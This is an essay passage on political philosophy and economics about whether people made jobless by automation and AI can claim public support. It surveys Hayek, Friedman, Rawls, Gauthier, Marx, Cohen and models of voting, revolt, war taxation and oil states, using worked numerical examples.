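Hayek and Friedman designed their schemes for a society in which most people work and pay tax. Suppose a country has 100 adults, 80 of whom earn $60,000 each, and the state pays the other 20 a minimum of $15,000 each. Machines then replace 60 of the workers, and the 20 workers who keep their jobs own the machines.

| | 80 earners | 20 earners, same total income | 20 earners, three times the income |
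|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | $4.8m | $1.2m | $1.2m |
| Income from machines | none | $3.6m | $13.2m |
| Cost of the minimum | $0.3m | $1.2m | $1.2m |
| Cost as a share of wages | 6.25% | 100% | 100% |
| Cost as a share of all income | 6.25% | 25% | 8.3% |

A tax on wages alone could no longer pay for the minimum, but a tax on all income could. If the country became three times as rich, the rate would be only slightly higher than before. The money would have to come mainly from the owners of machines, who can move some of their wealth abroad more easily than a nurse can move her job. Hayek's scheme does not require the minimum to rise with national wealth. In the last column, $15,000 is about a tenth of average income, down from nearly a third before the machines arrived.

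Friedman's negative income tax would still help people who can earn something. Suppose Rosa's labour is worth only $4 an hour and no minimum wage stops her from taking a job. If she earned $8,000 a year, a payment of $15,000 that falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned would bring her total income to $19,000. Ruth, whose work nobody wants, has no earnings to reduce the payment, so she would receive the full $15,000 as a grant.

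Less eligibility works much worse, because it requires relief to be below the lowest wage on offer. If the worst-paid independent worker makes $8,000 a year, relief must be less than $8,000, which is not enough for Rosa to live on. If she can earn nothing, no payment is low enough to satisfy the rule. Mill assumed that the poorest labourer could at least survive, so relief could be unpleasant without being fatal.

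The shame and hardship of the workhouse were also meant to separate people who could find work from those who truly needed help, since anyone who could get a job would rather take it than enter. When employers have no jobs to offer, harsh treatment cannot separate the two groups and only adds to the suffering of people who have no alternative. Modern job-search rules have the same defect. An official can learn something from a claimant's failure to find work while employers are hiring, but very little when thousands of people apply for each vacancy. When jobs are that scarce, Mill's instruction not to investigate claimants and Hayek's phrase "for any reason" would both work better than a rule that limits relief to disabled people.

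Some of Hayek's reasons for the minimum would also weaken. People buy fire insurance because their own house might burn, but owners who are sure they will never need the minimum would have no such motive to pay for it. Their remaining reasons would be moral duty and fear of desperate people. Hayek's argument about lost family and village ties would become stronger, because Ruth's relatives might well be out of work too.

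Hayek wrote in *The Constitution of Liberty* that reasonable people could argue for excluding recipients of public charity from elections, though he was discussing democratic theory and not proposing a reform. In the country above, Mill's rule would let 20 people decide how the other 80 lived, but without it the 80 could vote themselves whatever they liked. Hayek usually proposed to protect taxpayers with a single tax rate that the majority would also have to pay, but people with no income would pay nothing whatever the rate.

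Friedman warned that under his proposed negative income tax, a majority that willingly taxed itself to help an unfortunate minority might come to tax an unwilling minority for its own benefit. The only safeguard he could suggest was "the self-restraint and good will of the electorate".

### The case that liberal institutions will adapt

In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Goldstein and Salib see the same voting power as a reason for confidence. They argue that markets governed by democracy are the best institutions for the far future, including a world with AI that can do most human work. Prices would still reveal what people want, which a central planner could not simply look up, however powerful its computers. Competitive markets would still produce efficient outcomes, which governments could adjust through taxes and transfers. Elections would still let people remove bad rulers and reverse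 mistakes.

These arguments for markets depend on the transfers taking place, because markets only respond to the wants of people with money. Goldstein and Salib expect that the transfers will happen. Voters do not want to starve, and if AI displaced much of the workforce, the demand for redistribution would come from most of the electorate instead of a small poor minority. This majority demand, which Friedman feared, is in effect their safeguard. If people received enough of the income, they would remain the economy's main customers, and companies would go on producing what they wanted. Even if one private company owned all the AI, Goldstein and Salib think a democracy could tax, regulate or expropriate it, though they admit that this would slow growth.

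Goldstein and Salib compare today's pessimists with Karl Marx. Marx saw real dangers in industrial capitalism, including pressure on wages and the concentration of wealth and power, and he predicted they would lead to a crisis that only a new kind of society could resolve. Yet wages are now far higher than in his day, and Goldstein and Salib say that inequality is lower and political power more widely spread. Markets replaced old jobs such as coal mining with ones nobody could have imagined, such as ultrasound technician, and democracies built welfare states for people whom growth would otherwise have left behind. They argue that the details of this response were impossible to predict.

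The comparison is a good reason not to assume that nobody will react to a bad trend. But workers recovered while employers still needed them, and the timing suggests that this mattered a great deal. The historian Robert Allen found that British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Allen attributes this to investment catching up, which provided enough machinery to equip the workforce and made employers compete for workers.

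Two generations of workers had grown much richer by 1900, mainly through their wages. The welfare state came too late to explain this. The economic historian Peter Lindert puts British spending on social transfers at about 1 per cent of national output in that year. Goldstein and Salib describe two mechanisms, new jobs and redistribution, and new jobs accounted for most of the early gains. People without saleable labour would have only redistribution to rely on. Workers' economic importance may also have helped them to win redistribution, since they could strike as well as vote.

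Goldstein and Salib have two replies. First, they doubt that human labour will lose its value, for the reasons Smith and Imas give, comparative advantage and a taste for human service, though they accept that wages could fall if AI competes with people for scarce resources. Second, they think elections give people without jobs enough power over AI's owners, even without a threat of revolt. A majority in a working democracy can outvote a few owners, but it is less clear whether owners who no longer need workers would leave that democracy intact. The British record can't show this, because employers there never stopped needing workers.

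Goldstein and Salib identify one way voting could fail. AIs are easy to copy, and their makers can shape their preferences, so if AIs could vote, whoever bought the most computing power could decide the election. Goldstein and Salib suggest capping AIs' share of the vote or denying the vote to AIs that merely act for a human owner, and writing such rules into constitutions so that an ordinary majority could not repeal them.

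## Social contract and exploitation theories, which assume that people are needed

The classical liberals who wanted to guarantee Ruth a minimum appealed to prudence, compassion or God's purposes. Social contract theorists look for a firmer basis in rules that everyone would have good reason to accept. Marxists argue that owners live off other people's work and have no right to what they take. Both arguments developed in societies where the rich needed the poor to obey the rules or make the goods, but nobody now has a use for Ruth's work.

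### Hume's powerless creatures

The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that people keep rules of justice, especially rules about property, because everyone gains from them. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he tested this by imagining different circumstances. Nobody would need property if nature supplied everything in abundance, but people starving in a besieged city would stop respecting it. He noted that governments open private granaries without the owners' consent even in much milder shortages.

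Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak ever to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought "the laws of humanity" would require us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice, and they would own things only as long as we let them. Hume thought humans stood in this relation to animals. He added that Europeans had been tempted to see Native Americans in the same way, and had thrown off all restraints of justice and even of humanity in dealing with them.

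The philosopher Annette Baier points out in *Hume on Resentment* that the creatures Hume imagines can obey, give up their possessions and resent their treatment, and lack only the power to do anything about it.

Ruth meets Hume's condition, the ability to resist, because she and others like her can make trouble even if they are unproductive. But her right to justice depends on how well owners can protect themselves, and it would lapse if they had machines that could guard their property without human help. The political philosopher Brian Barry objected in *Theories of Justice* (1989) that people normally think justice matters most where power is most unequal. A defender of Hume could reply that Hume was explaining why people keep rules of justice, and that he took the duty of kindness seriously, but Ruth would still have nothing to appeal to if people stopped being kind.

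### Gauthier's bargain

The philosopher David Gauthier turned the idea of mutual benefit into an exact theory in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He asked what terms self-interested people would accept if they knew their own talents. Each person starts with what they could get without cooperating, and they bargain only over the extra that cooperation produces. Everyone first claims as much of the extra as they could get, and then they all give up the same fraction of their claims.

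Suppose Ann can grow 10 units of food alone, Ben can grow 4, and together they can grow 20. They split the 6-unit gain from cooperating equally, so Ann gets 13 units and Ben gets 7. If Ben could grow nothing alone and added nothing to Ann's harvest, there would be no gain to share and he would get nothing. If caring for him took 3 units and he could produce only 1, Ann would lose 2 units by including him, so she would have no reason to agree.

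Gauthier accepted this result. He wrote that talk of helping disabled people to lead productive lives hides an issue that nobody wants to face, "when the services required exceed any possible products". He placed people disabled from birth, along with animals, outside a morality based on mutual benefit. He did not see retired people as a problem, because they had earned their support by working earlier. Ruth could make the same argument about her years in the warehouse, though it is unclear how much support they would have earned her. A 20-year-old who has never found a job could not make this argument.

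People with no labour to sell lose out under a social contract because the others gain nothing by including them. Eggers points out in *Applied ethics A challenge to contractarianism* that being unable to consent does not exclude anyone, since the agreement is purely hypothetical.

Some people without work could be included in the bargain through those who love them. A working father would refuse any bargain that let his disabled daughter starve, and the others might accept his condition because they need his work. This protects people only if someone in the family is still useful to others, and machines may have replaced Ruth's relatives too. Gauthier also ruled out gains that people make by worsening someone else's position before the bargaining starts. Like Nozick's condition on taking land, this rule protects only what Ruth would have had without the others.

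### Rawls's cooperating citizens

The American philosopher John Rawls removed the bargaining power that decides the outcome in Gauthier's theory. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he imagined people choosing rules behind a "veil of ignorance". As Peter Carruthers explains in *Contractualism and Animals*, these people know the general truths of psychology and economics but not their own intelligence or other personal qualities. Rawls argued that, because any of them might turn out to be poor, they would choose the *difference principle*, which allows unequal incomes only if the inequality makes the worst-off group as well off as possible.

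Suppose a country can choose among three tax systems. Low taxes would leave owners with $180,000 a year each and people like Ruth with $10,000. Medium taxes would leave them with $130,000 and $40,000. High taxes would discourage investment so much that owners would have $60,000 and Ruth $35,000. Under the difference principle, the country should choose medium taxes, because they leave Ruth with the most. Her $40,000 would be far more than Locke's or Malthus's opponents asked for, and it would rise if the country could afford more.

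Rawls's worst-off group consists of people who work. He assumed that all citizens cooperate fully in society over a complete life, and he postponed the case of people too disabled to do so. He argued that people who choose to surf all day at Malibu are not entitled to public support, and he proposed to count their extra leisure as a benefit equal to what the worst-off workers receive. In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001) he noted that he was assuming jobs were not scarce.

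Ruth would take a job if there were one, so her free time is not a benefit she has chosen. She can also act on fair terms and form and pursue a plan for her own life, which are the abilities Rawls required of citizens. Without the assumption about jobs, his theory seems to treat her as a full citizen.

Some of Rawls's reasons for the difference principle still give Ruth little support. He argued that everyone's well-being depends on cooperation, so its terms should be good enough that those who have less cooperate willingly. The owner of a fully automated warehouse could reply that he doesn't need Ruth's cooperation. Rawls also argued that nobody deserves their talents or the family they were born into. That argument does not depend on anyone being needed, and it weakens the owner's claim to everything the warehouse earns.

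### Critics of contract theory

Martha Nussbaum argues in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that contract theorists confuse the people who design the rules with the people the rules are meant to benefit. Only people who can reason and negotiate can design the rules, but that is no reason to deny others the benefits. She argues that human dignity requires a just society to bring everyone up to a minimum level of ten capabilities, including bodily health, the use of one's senses and imagination, and some control over one's surroundings. Ruth would be entitled to that minimum however little she produces.

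Eva Feder Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities, argues in *Love's Labor* (1999) that contract theorists treat dependence as an exception, although everybody needs years of care as a child and most people will need it again. Those who give that care can't compete on equal terms while they do so, and she argues that society therefore owes them support as well. Her argument applies to Rosa's husband Tom, who looks after their daughter all day without pay. It applies less closely to Ruth, who can look after herself and needs only money.

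Barry's own answer, in *Justice as Impartiality* (1995), was that fair rules are the ones nobody could reasonably reject. Ruth could reasonably reject a rule that left her without food in a rich country, while owners could hardly object to a small tax. Barry assumed that people want to be able to justify their conduct to others, whereas Gauthier wanted an argument that would work even for people who do not. Barry's theory implies that an owner who refuses the tax acts unjustly, but it gives him no reason to pay unless he already cares about justice.

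Other philosophers have tried to repair Rawls's theory from within. Cynthia Stark proposed in 2007 that people should assume full cooperation when they choose the basic principles but drop the assumption when they set the social minimum, which would then cover people who can't work. In 2009 Christie Hartley proposed a wider idea of contribution that includes taking part in relationships of mutual respect. Ruth contributes in this sense. She also obeys property law, which would be much more expensive to enforce if millions of people like her stopped. That argument, like Hume's, weakens as enforcement gets cheaper.

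### Able and Infirm

In G. A. Cohen's example, Able can farm the land he and Infirm jointly own only if Infirm, who can't work, agrees. The amount of food she can bargain for with this veto depends on how much he can grow. Suppose each of them needs 1 unit a day to live.

If Able could grow less than 1 unit, both would die. If he could grow 1.5, there would be enough for only one of them. Infirm would have no reason except spite to refuse permission, since refusing would kill Able without saving her. If he could grow exactly 2 units, she would insist on her 1 unit and both would live. If he can grow 6 units, they have 4 to bargain over beyond the 2 they need to survive. Without a deal nobody eats, so if they want food equally badly and bargain equally well, each gets 3 units.

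| Who owns the land | Able gets | Infirm gets |
|---|---|---|
| Able | 6 | 0 |
| Each owns half | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Both own all of it jointly | 3 | 3 |

When each owns half the land, Able grows 3 units on his own half whatever Infirm decides, and they bargain over the 3 units that he can grow on hers. Infirm might have to accept less than 1.5 units, because she would starve without a deal and he would not.

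Infirm does no work in any of these cases, and her share depends entirely on what she owns. The same would be true if a machine could farm the land at almost no cost. If Able owned the land, he could stop working and still keep all 6 units. If Infirm owned both the land and the machine, Able would get nothing, even though his work had once fed them both. If they owned everything jointly, each could still block the other, so each would still get 3 units. The veto would then protect Able as it protects Infirm, because he would be as unproductive as she is.

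The equal split depends on Able being unable to outlast Infirm. If he had a year's food in store and she had none, he could wait until she accepted almost any offer. People without work usually have less savings than owners of companies, so a veto would be worth less to them than it is to Infirm.

Millions of joint owners would also have to decide by majority vote, because otherwise any one of them could stop production. In the country where 20 of 100 adults still have jobs, the other 80 could then refuse to let land and machines be used unless they got a share of the output. If only 30 were out of work, the other 70 could outvote them and give them nothing.

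Libertarians object that nobody ever owned the earth jointly, so Infirm has no veto. Cohen (1986), in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, admitted that joint ownership is inconsistent with Able's being truly his own master. But he pointed out that a worker without property is in a similar position, since she can't use her abilities without permission from someone who owns land or tools. Ruth has asked such owners for permission, and they have all refused.

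### Ricardo on machinery

Nineteenth-century socialists complained instead that owners took too much from the people who did the work. To support their suspicion of machines, they could quote David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day. Ricardo had at first said little about machinery in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, and elsewhere he had supported the view that it benefited everyone. In the book's third edition (1821), he added a chapter explaining that he had changed his mind. He wrote that workers' fear of machines was not based on "prejudice and error", because employers could gain from a machine that left labourers worse off.

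His example is a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays the workers. Each year the workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000. This replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000, which the capitalist spends. One year, half the workers instead build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce necessities worth £7,500. His capital is still worth £20,000 and his profit is still £2,000. But once he has spent the profit, only £5,500 of the necessities remains to pay wages the next year, so he can employ fewer than half as many people.

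From then on, he needs only enough output to replace the £5,500 and make his £2,000 profit. Total output has fallen from £15,000 to £7,500, but he has no reason to care. Ricardo called the total the *gross* product and the part that goes to profit and rent the *net* product. Wages depend on the gross product, but employers pursue the net product.

He saw the same conflict for whole countries. Marx, in *Theories of Surplus Value*, quotes a passage in which Ricardo imagines 5 million workers who produce enough food and clothing for 10 million people, which leaves half to support armies or pay taxes. If the country needed 7 million workers to produce enough for 12 million, the same amount would be left over. The extra 2 million people would consume everything they added, so the state would gain nothing from them.

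Ricardo did not want to discourage machines. He thought they came into use gradually and that cheaper goods would allow owners to save more and hire more people, perhaps as servants. He also warned that capital would move abroad if a country resisted machines. His friend J. R. McCulloch was more optimistic. According to *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery* (2019), he argued in 1821 that machines lower prices, which raises demand, and that the growth in production gives displaced workers new jobs. British wages later rose strongly, as McCulloch would have predicted, but only after lagging far behind output for decades.

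Both men assumed that growing production needs workers. Ricardo said that any capital that stayed in the country must create some demand for labour, because people have to build machines and operate them. This would no longer hold if machines could build and run other machines. Ricardo had already described a similar case with horses. If a farmer employs 100 men and finds that the food 50 of them eat would produce more if it went to horses, he will replace the 50. Unless his income grows enough to pay for the men as well as the horses, some of the men will be out of work.

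### Marx's surplus population

Karl Marx argued in *Capital* (1867) that unemployment is a permanent part of capitalism. He expected a growing share of capital to go on machines and materials and a shrinking share on wages. If a capital of £6,000 triples to £18,000 while the share spent on wages falls from 50 to 20 per cent, the amount spent on wages rises by only a fifth, from £3,000 to £3,600. The population looking for work may well grow faster than that.

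Marx called the people left over a *relative surplus population* because there were too many of them for employers' needs, rather than for the food supply. He also called them an *industrial reserve army* because he thought employers benefited from having them. Factories can hire them to expand at once in a boom, and in quieter times their competition makes people with jobs accept lower pay and longer hours. Marx gave the example of English farming in the 1850s, when labourers left for railways, mines and the army, and pay in Wiltshire rose from 7 to 8 shillings a week. Farmers bought more machinery and soon again had more labourers than they needed.

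If the packers in Ruth's old warehouse earn $20 an hour and several unemployed people would do the job for $14, the manager can refuse a pay rise or cut wages. The unemployed serve his interests without doing any work for him. Marx's remedy was for unions to bring employed and unemployed workers together, so that employers could not use one group against the other.

That remedy depends on the unemployed being able to replace those who have jobs. Once robots pack boxes for $4 an hour, they hold wages down far more effectively than Ruth does, so packers don't fear her competition and unions don't need her support to win a strike. Marx recognised a group at the very bottom, including the old, the injured and others unable to work, whom he called the dead weight of the reserve army. He said capitalists shifted most of the cost of supporting them on to workers and the lower middle class. He did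 not expect most of the population to end up in that group.

### Why excluded people cannot strike

Erik Olin Wright, an American Marxist sociologist, distinguished people whom the rich exploit from people whom they only exclude. In *A Neo-Marxist class analysis*, Wright (2004) sets three conditions for exploitation: one group's welfare depends on another's deprivation, that deprivation results from excluding the worse-off group from productive resources, and the better-off group gains by taking the fruits of the other's labour. If only the last condition is missing, he calls the relation *nonexploitative economic oppression*.

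An exploiter needs the people he exploits, whereas someone who only excludes others from land would lose nothing if they vanished. Peschanski (2012), in *Exploitation and Oppression in Erik Olin Wright's Social Theory*, quotes an earlier work by Wright, which says that such oppressors "would be happy if the oppressed simply disappeared". Wright's main example is the European settlers who wanted Native Americans' land but did not depend on their labour, so they could pursue genocide. Settlers in South Africa also took land, but they needed African workers.

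Exploited people have power because they control their own effort. Wright says humans are "conscious agents, not robots", so they can always work slowly or stop, and employers have to pay supervisors, offer promotions or win workers' loyalty. He thinks exploiters also have to persuade workers that the system is fair, which pushes them to take some account of workers' interests, while people who only exclude others mainly need to quiet their own consciences.

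Suppose a warehouse's 100 packers add $20 million a year to its income and earn $8 million a year between them. A month's strike costs the owner about $1.7 million in lost income and saves him about $0.7 million in wages, so he loses about $1 million. A 10 per cent pay rise would cost him $800,000 a year, so he might well grant it to avoid one strike. Once he has replaced the packers with robots, their refusal to work would cost him nothing.

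Ruth might still get help from workers whom employers need. Electricians or engineers could do serious damage if they stopped work on her behalf. In Marx's day, employed workers had a selfish reason to support the unemployed, who might otherwise take their jobs for lower pay. Engineers would have no such reason to help Ruth, because she can't do their work. They would have to act out of sympathy, or out of fear that employers would soon stop needing them too.

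Peschanski replies to Wright that people who seem superfluous, such as Marx's reserve army, can still matter to exploiters because they discipline those who have jobs. This is a good correction for most unemployment today, but being useful in this way gives them little to bargain with. Employers benefit from the desperation of the unemployed, so relieving it would remove the benefit.

The American economist John Roemer, in *A General Theory of Exploitation and Class* (1982), offered a test of exploitation that does cover people without work. Roughly, a group is exploited if it would be better off leaving with an equal share of society's productive property, and everyone else would be worse off. In the corn economy of Coles and Hammond, after the labour-saving tool arrives, the sixty landless people get nothing and each landowner gets 5 units. With equal shares of land, everyone would get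 2, so by Roemer's test the landowners exploit people they never employ. His definition gives the landless a stronger moral complaint than Wright's does, but no more power to act on it.

### Land that others want and labour that they don't

In *To Make Live or Let Die?* (2010), the anthropologist Tania Murray Li describes rural parts of Asia where companies or governments want land for plantations, mines or dams but have little use for the people who live there. Marx had described English peasants losing their land and becoming the workforce of capitalist farms and factories. Li argues that many people who lose land today will never find such work, because the new businesses need few workers and the cities have no jobs for them. She thinks it is a mistake to call them a reserve army, since nobody is keeping them for future work.

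This is Wright's distinction in practice, except that the villagers start with land that others want. Before they lose it, they can sometimes block a road or refuse to sign. Afterwards, they have neither land nor a job from which to strike. Li therefore doesn't expect employers' need for workers to explain why anyone keeps such people alive. She points instead to political movements, including those in India that won public guarantees of food and paid work.

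Tania Li's *Land's End* (2014) describes how highland farmers on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi began planting cacao on land that they had previously shared. Planting trees made a plot private, and over about twenty years some families accumulated land while their neighbours and relatives lost theirs. No company drove out the people who lost their land, but they found very little wage work and ended up in the same position as people displaced by a plantation. Under a theory that gives claims only to victims of theft, they would have no claim.

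### Common ownership without work

Marxists have an answer that does not depend on anyone being needed. If the public owned the land and machines, Ruth would have a share as an owner, just as Infirm does, and would not have to threaten a strike to receive it. But ending exploitation would not be enough by itself, because the exclusion that harms Ruth involves no exploitation in Wright's sense.

In the *Critique of the Gotha Programme* (1875), Marx described an early stage of communism in which people receive goods in proportion to their work. Society would first set aside funds for investment, schools and people unable to work. He compared the last of these funds to the poor relief of his day. Under this rule, Ruth would again live on whatever minimum other people chose. Society would give "to each according to his needs" only at a later stage, when wealth was abundant.

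Cohen came to doubt that such abundance was possible. According to the London Review of Books' review of *Self-Ownership, Freedom and Equality*, he thought the ecological crisis forces socialists to plan for scarce resources. Without abundance, an equal society would have to oblige talented people to work for the benefit of others. Marxists had preferred not to discuss the idea that people fully own themselves and their abilities, but they would then have to reject it.

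Cohen argued that equal ownership of property also would not last when work matters, because differences in talent, luck and willingness to take risks would soon allow some people to hire others. His one exception was that equal shares of natural resources would keep people nearly equal if those resources needed no labour. Full automation would come close to that case, since talent would add little to what anyone could produce. It would also ease the conflict between equality and self-ownership, because nobody would have to work for anyone else. Land and energy would still be scarce, so people would have to decide how to divide them.

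Many socialists also believed that workers deserve the full product of their labour. Cohen saw that this belief does not help people who produce nothing, and can even count against them, because any support they receive must come from what others made. Socialists could overlook the problem while the people who produced the wealth were also the poorest and most numerous. Marx expected workers to take over the factories partly because the factories could not run without them. In a largely automated economy, people without work could still be poor and in the majority, but production would continue without them.

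## Why governments support people who do not produce

Even if Ruth has a just claim to part of her country's wealth, someone with power has to honour it. Governments already do this for millions of people who produce nothing for sale. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) puts public social spending in developed countries at between 15 and 35 per cent of output, up from less than 10 per cent early in the twentieth century. Economists and political scientists disagree about why governments spend this money. If governments spend it because they need people to work, pay tax or fight, they may stop when that need ends.

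### Voters who want a share

The simplest explanation is that people vote for this support. Meltzer and Richard (1981), in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government*, imagine a flat tax on earnings that pays for an equal grant to everyone. Anyone who earns less than the average gets back more than they pay, and most voters do earn less, because a few very high earners pull the average up. The *median voter*, who has as many people earning more than them as earning less, decides the tax rate because neither half can form a majority without them.

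Suppose the average person earns $50,000, the median voter earns $30,000, and the government shares tax revenue equally among everyone. If nobody changed their behaviour, a 10 per cent tax would cost the median voter $3,000 and bring them $5,000. People work less when a tax takes more of their wages, so voters would not choose to tax everything. If each percentage point of tax cut everyone's earnings by 1 per cent of their untaxed level, the median voter would do best with a tax of about 29 per cent, counting the value of their extra free time. A voter without work has no wages to lose and wants whichever rate raises the most money, which here is 50 per cent and would pay everyone $12,500 a year.

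On this account Ruth needs a vote but not a job, and she would get the most if most voters were like her. However, Meltzer and Richard leave out capital, so their voters can tax only income from work. Owners of machines would respond to a tax by investing less or moving abroad, and nobody knows which rate would then raise the most money. Real voters can also choose who gets the money, and a working majority might prefer pensions and family tax credits to a grant that includes Ruth.

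Luo, Pickering and Santos Monteiro (2017), in *Inequality and the Size of Government*, note that the data often contradict the median-voter theory's prediction that governments redistribute more where the average income is further above the median. The United States, for example, has more unequal incomes than most of western Europe but redistributes less. Some evidence also suggests that policy in rich democracies shifts towards the wishes of whichever group is getting richer, which would disadvantage people whose incomes had collapsed.

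### Supporters and taxpayers

*Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) argues that leaders stay in office by rewarding the people whose support keeps them there, the *winning coalition*. A dictator with $1 billion to spend and 1,000 essential supporters can give each of them $1 million. A president who needs 5 million votes could give each voter only $200 from the same budget, so clinics and roads that everyone can use are a cheaper way to win support. People who don't work can use the clinics too, but a leader who didn't need their votes could still exclude them from cash benefits.

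Leaders also gain revenue by spending on people. Suppose that schooling a child costs $150,000 and raises the tax that child pays over a lifetime by $300,000. A leader who cared only about money would pay for the schooling. If machines did all the work that schooling prepares people for, the schooling would bring in no extra tax, and the same leader would not pay for it.

Some public goods, such as a free press and freedom of assembly, also help rebels to organise. A ruler who depends on taxes faces a dilemma when his subjects grow restless, because repressing them also shrinks the economy he taxes. A ruler who lives on oil or foreign aid loses less revenue by repressing them. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that governments with such income responded to revolutionary pressure by cutting public goods and becoming more authoritarian, while governments without it tended to spend more on public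 goods and become more democratic. People with no labour to sell bring in no tax revenue for either kind of ruler.

### The threat of revolt

People who produce nothing can still threaten to seize or destroy what others have. Suppose the owners of a country's machines receive its entire output of 100, and everyone else earns nothing. A revolt would succeed with probability *q* and would destroy 40 whether or not it succeeded. Successful rebels would take the remaining 60, and failed ones would get nothing. A revolt is worth 60*q* to the rebels on average, so the owners can prevent one by paying them that amount.

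If *q* is one half, the owners pay 30 and keep 70. If they refused, they would have an even chance of keeping 60 or nothing, worth 30 on average. At any value of *q*, paying leaves them 40 better off than fighting, because it saves the output that a revolt would destroy.

What the rebels could produce does not affect the payment. People who earn nothing are readier to rebel than people with wages, who would risk losing them. But the payment depends heavily on *q*. If the owners bought armed drones that cut *q* to 1 per cent, the payment would fall to 0.6.

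Greater wealth has the opposite effect, making the owners more willing to pay for support. If feeding everyone without an income takes 5 units, the owners would pay only if *q* were at least 8.3 per cent. If output were ten times as large and a revolt destroyed the same fraction of it, a *q* of 0.83 per cent would be enough. A very rich elite might therefore feed everyone to remove even a small risk of revolt, though it would have no reason to do much more.

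The rich may pay the poor to prevent a revolt, then stop once the danger has passed. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) uses this problem to explain why elites gave poor people the vote in the nineteenth century. In the paper's model a revolt always succeeds, but the poor can organise one only in certain years. Suppose a revolt would bring the poor 30 a year from then on. The rich can pay them at most 40 a year, because at higher tax rates people would move their production to where it can't be taxed. If a revolt is possible only one year in ten, the poor can expect 40 in those years and nothing in the others, or about 4 a year on average, so they revolt. If the rich give them the vote instead, the poor can vote themselves 40 every year and have no reason to revolt.

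A constant threat of revolt makes democracy less likely. If the poor could revolt nine years in ten, occasional payments would average 36 a year, more than the 30 from a revolt, so the rich could pay them and keep power. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party of the time, built a welfare state without giving voters control of the government.

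Britain widened the right to vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent in 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson think fear of revolution was the main reason poorer men got the vote in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. They accept that changes in the elite's moral views, competition between factions for new voters and middle-class pressure for reform also played a part, especially in votes for women.

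These explanations also assume that the rich can't take the vote back, since it is hard to exclude people once they have formed parties. One reason is that soldiers and police may refuse to help. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained their president and sent troops into Moscow, but their coup collapsed within days, partly because commanders would not storm the Russian parliament. Plotters who could use obedient machines instead of soldiers would not face such refusals.

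### Soldiers

Another possibility is that people won their share by fighting in their country's wars. Scheve and Stasavage, in *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*, collected top tax rates on income and inheritance for twenty countries over two centuries. They found that top rates rose steeply around the two world wars and later fell, and they conclude that neither votes for the poor nor high inequality was enough to make governments tax the rich heavily.

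Scheve and Stasavage explain high wartime taxes on the rich by voters' sense of fairness. Governments conscripted young men but not capital, and factory owners profited from wartime demand. Many voters who would otherwise have wanted the same tax rate for everybody accepted higher rates on the rich as compensation. That support ended with the mass armies. Taxes rose from an average of 20 per cent of output in 1950 to 43 per cent by the end of the century, but governments cut top rates over the same period. Scheve and Stasavage think that precision weapons and drones have made mass armies unnecessary, so they don't expect conscription to bring back high taxes on the rich.

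Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, studied up to 18 countries and found that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. If automation concentrates wealth, elites may be better able to block such tax increases.

But Ruth could benefit from the fairness argument without fighting in a war, because it applies whenever voters believe that the state has favoured the rich. They might believe this if governments gave AI companies cheap land and power or excused them from ordinary rules. However, voters could demand only that the government withdraw the favours, which would give Ruth nothing.

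### Goodwill

When a state supports a woman with a severe intellectual disability who has never worked, paid tax or threatened anyone, a few relatives' votes can't explain it. Concern for others is the best explanation, so altruism is evidently one reason governments support people who do not produce.

Foreign aid gives a rough idea of how much governments will give out of goodwill to people who have no vote, though governments also use aid to buy influence. Rich donor countries gave about a third of 1 per cent of their national income in 2024, a small fraction of what they spend on social programmes at home. The same share of American output would be about $300 a year for each American, roughly a quarter of the World Bank's poverty line. If output per head quadrupled, the same share would be enough to bring a person with no other income up to that line. A rich enough country could therefore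 keep everyone alive even if its goodwill were weak, but at a very low standard of living.

People care more about fellow citizens than about foreigners, so foreign aid probably understates what they would give at home. Aid also shows the weakness of relying on goodwill. When the United States closed its aid agency in 2025, the people abroad who lost its support could not vote out the politicians responsible.

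### States that live on oil

States funded by oil are the closest existing example of a government that doesn't need its people's taxes. The political scientist Michael Ross and others argued that oil keeps dictators in power by letting them lower taxes and buy loyalty. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in 2011 with data going back to 1800. They compared each country with its own past and found no sign that oil held democracy back. They judged that 45 of 53 countries that relied on natural resources had either benefited politically or seen no effect.

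Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the relationship between oil and democracy depends on the period. Only a few countries produced much oil before the 1940s, and until the 1970s a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of the producers, and five times the rate of those producing at least $500 of oil per person a year. Andersen and Ross also point out that most of the 53 countries had become somewhat more democratic, but countries without oil had moved much further.

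Oil seems to have become an obstacle to democracy only when the money went to rulers, which supports the idea that rulers listen less to people whose taxes they don't need. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, report that researchers still disagree about whether oil generally hinders democracy, the effect known as the political resource curse, though there is substantial evidence that it stabilises authoritarian rule. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries between 1935 and 2014 and found signs of a curse only when they did not account for pre-existing democratic institutions. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, find that a huge oil discovery has not transformed politics in Guyana as the theory would suggest.

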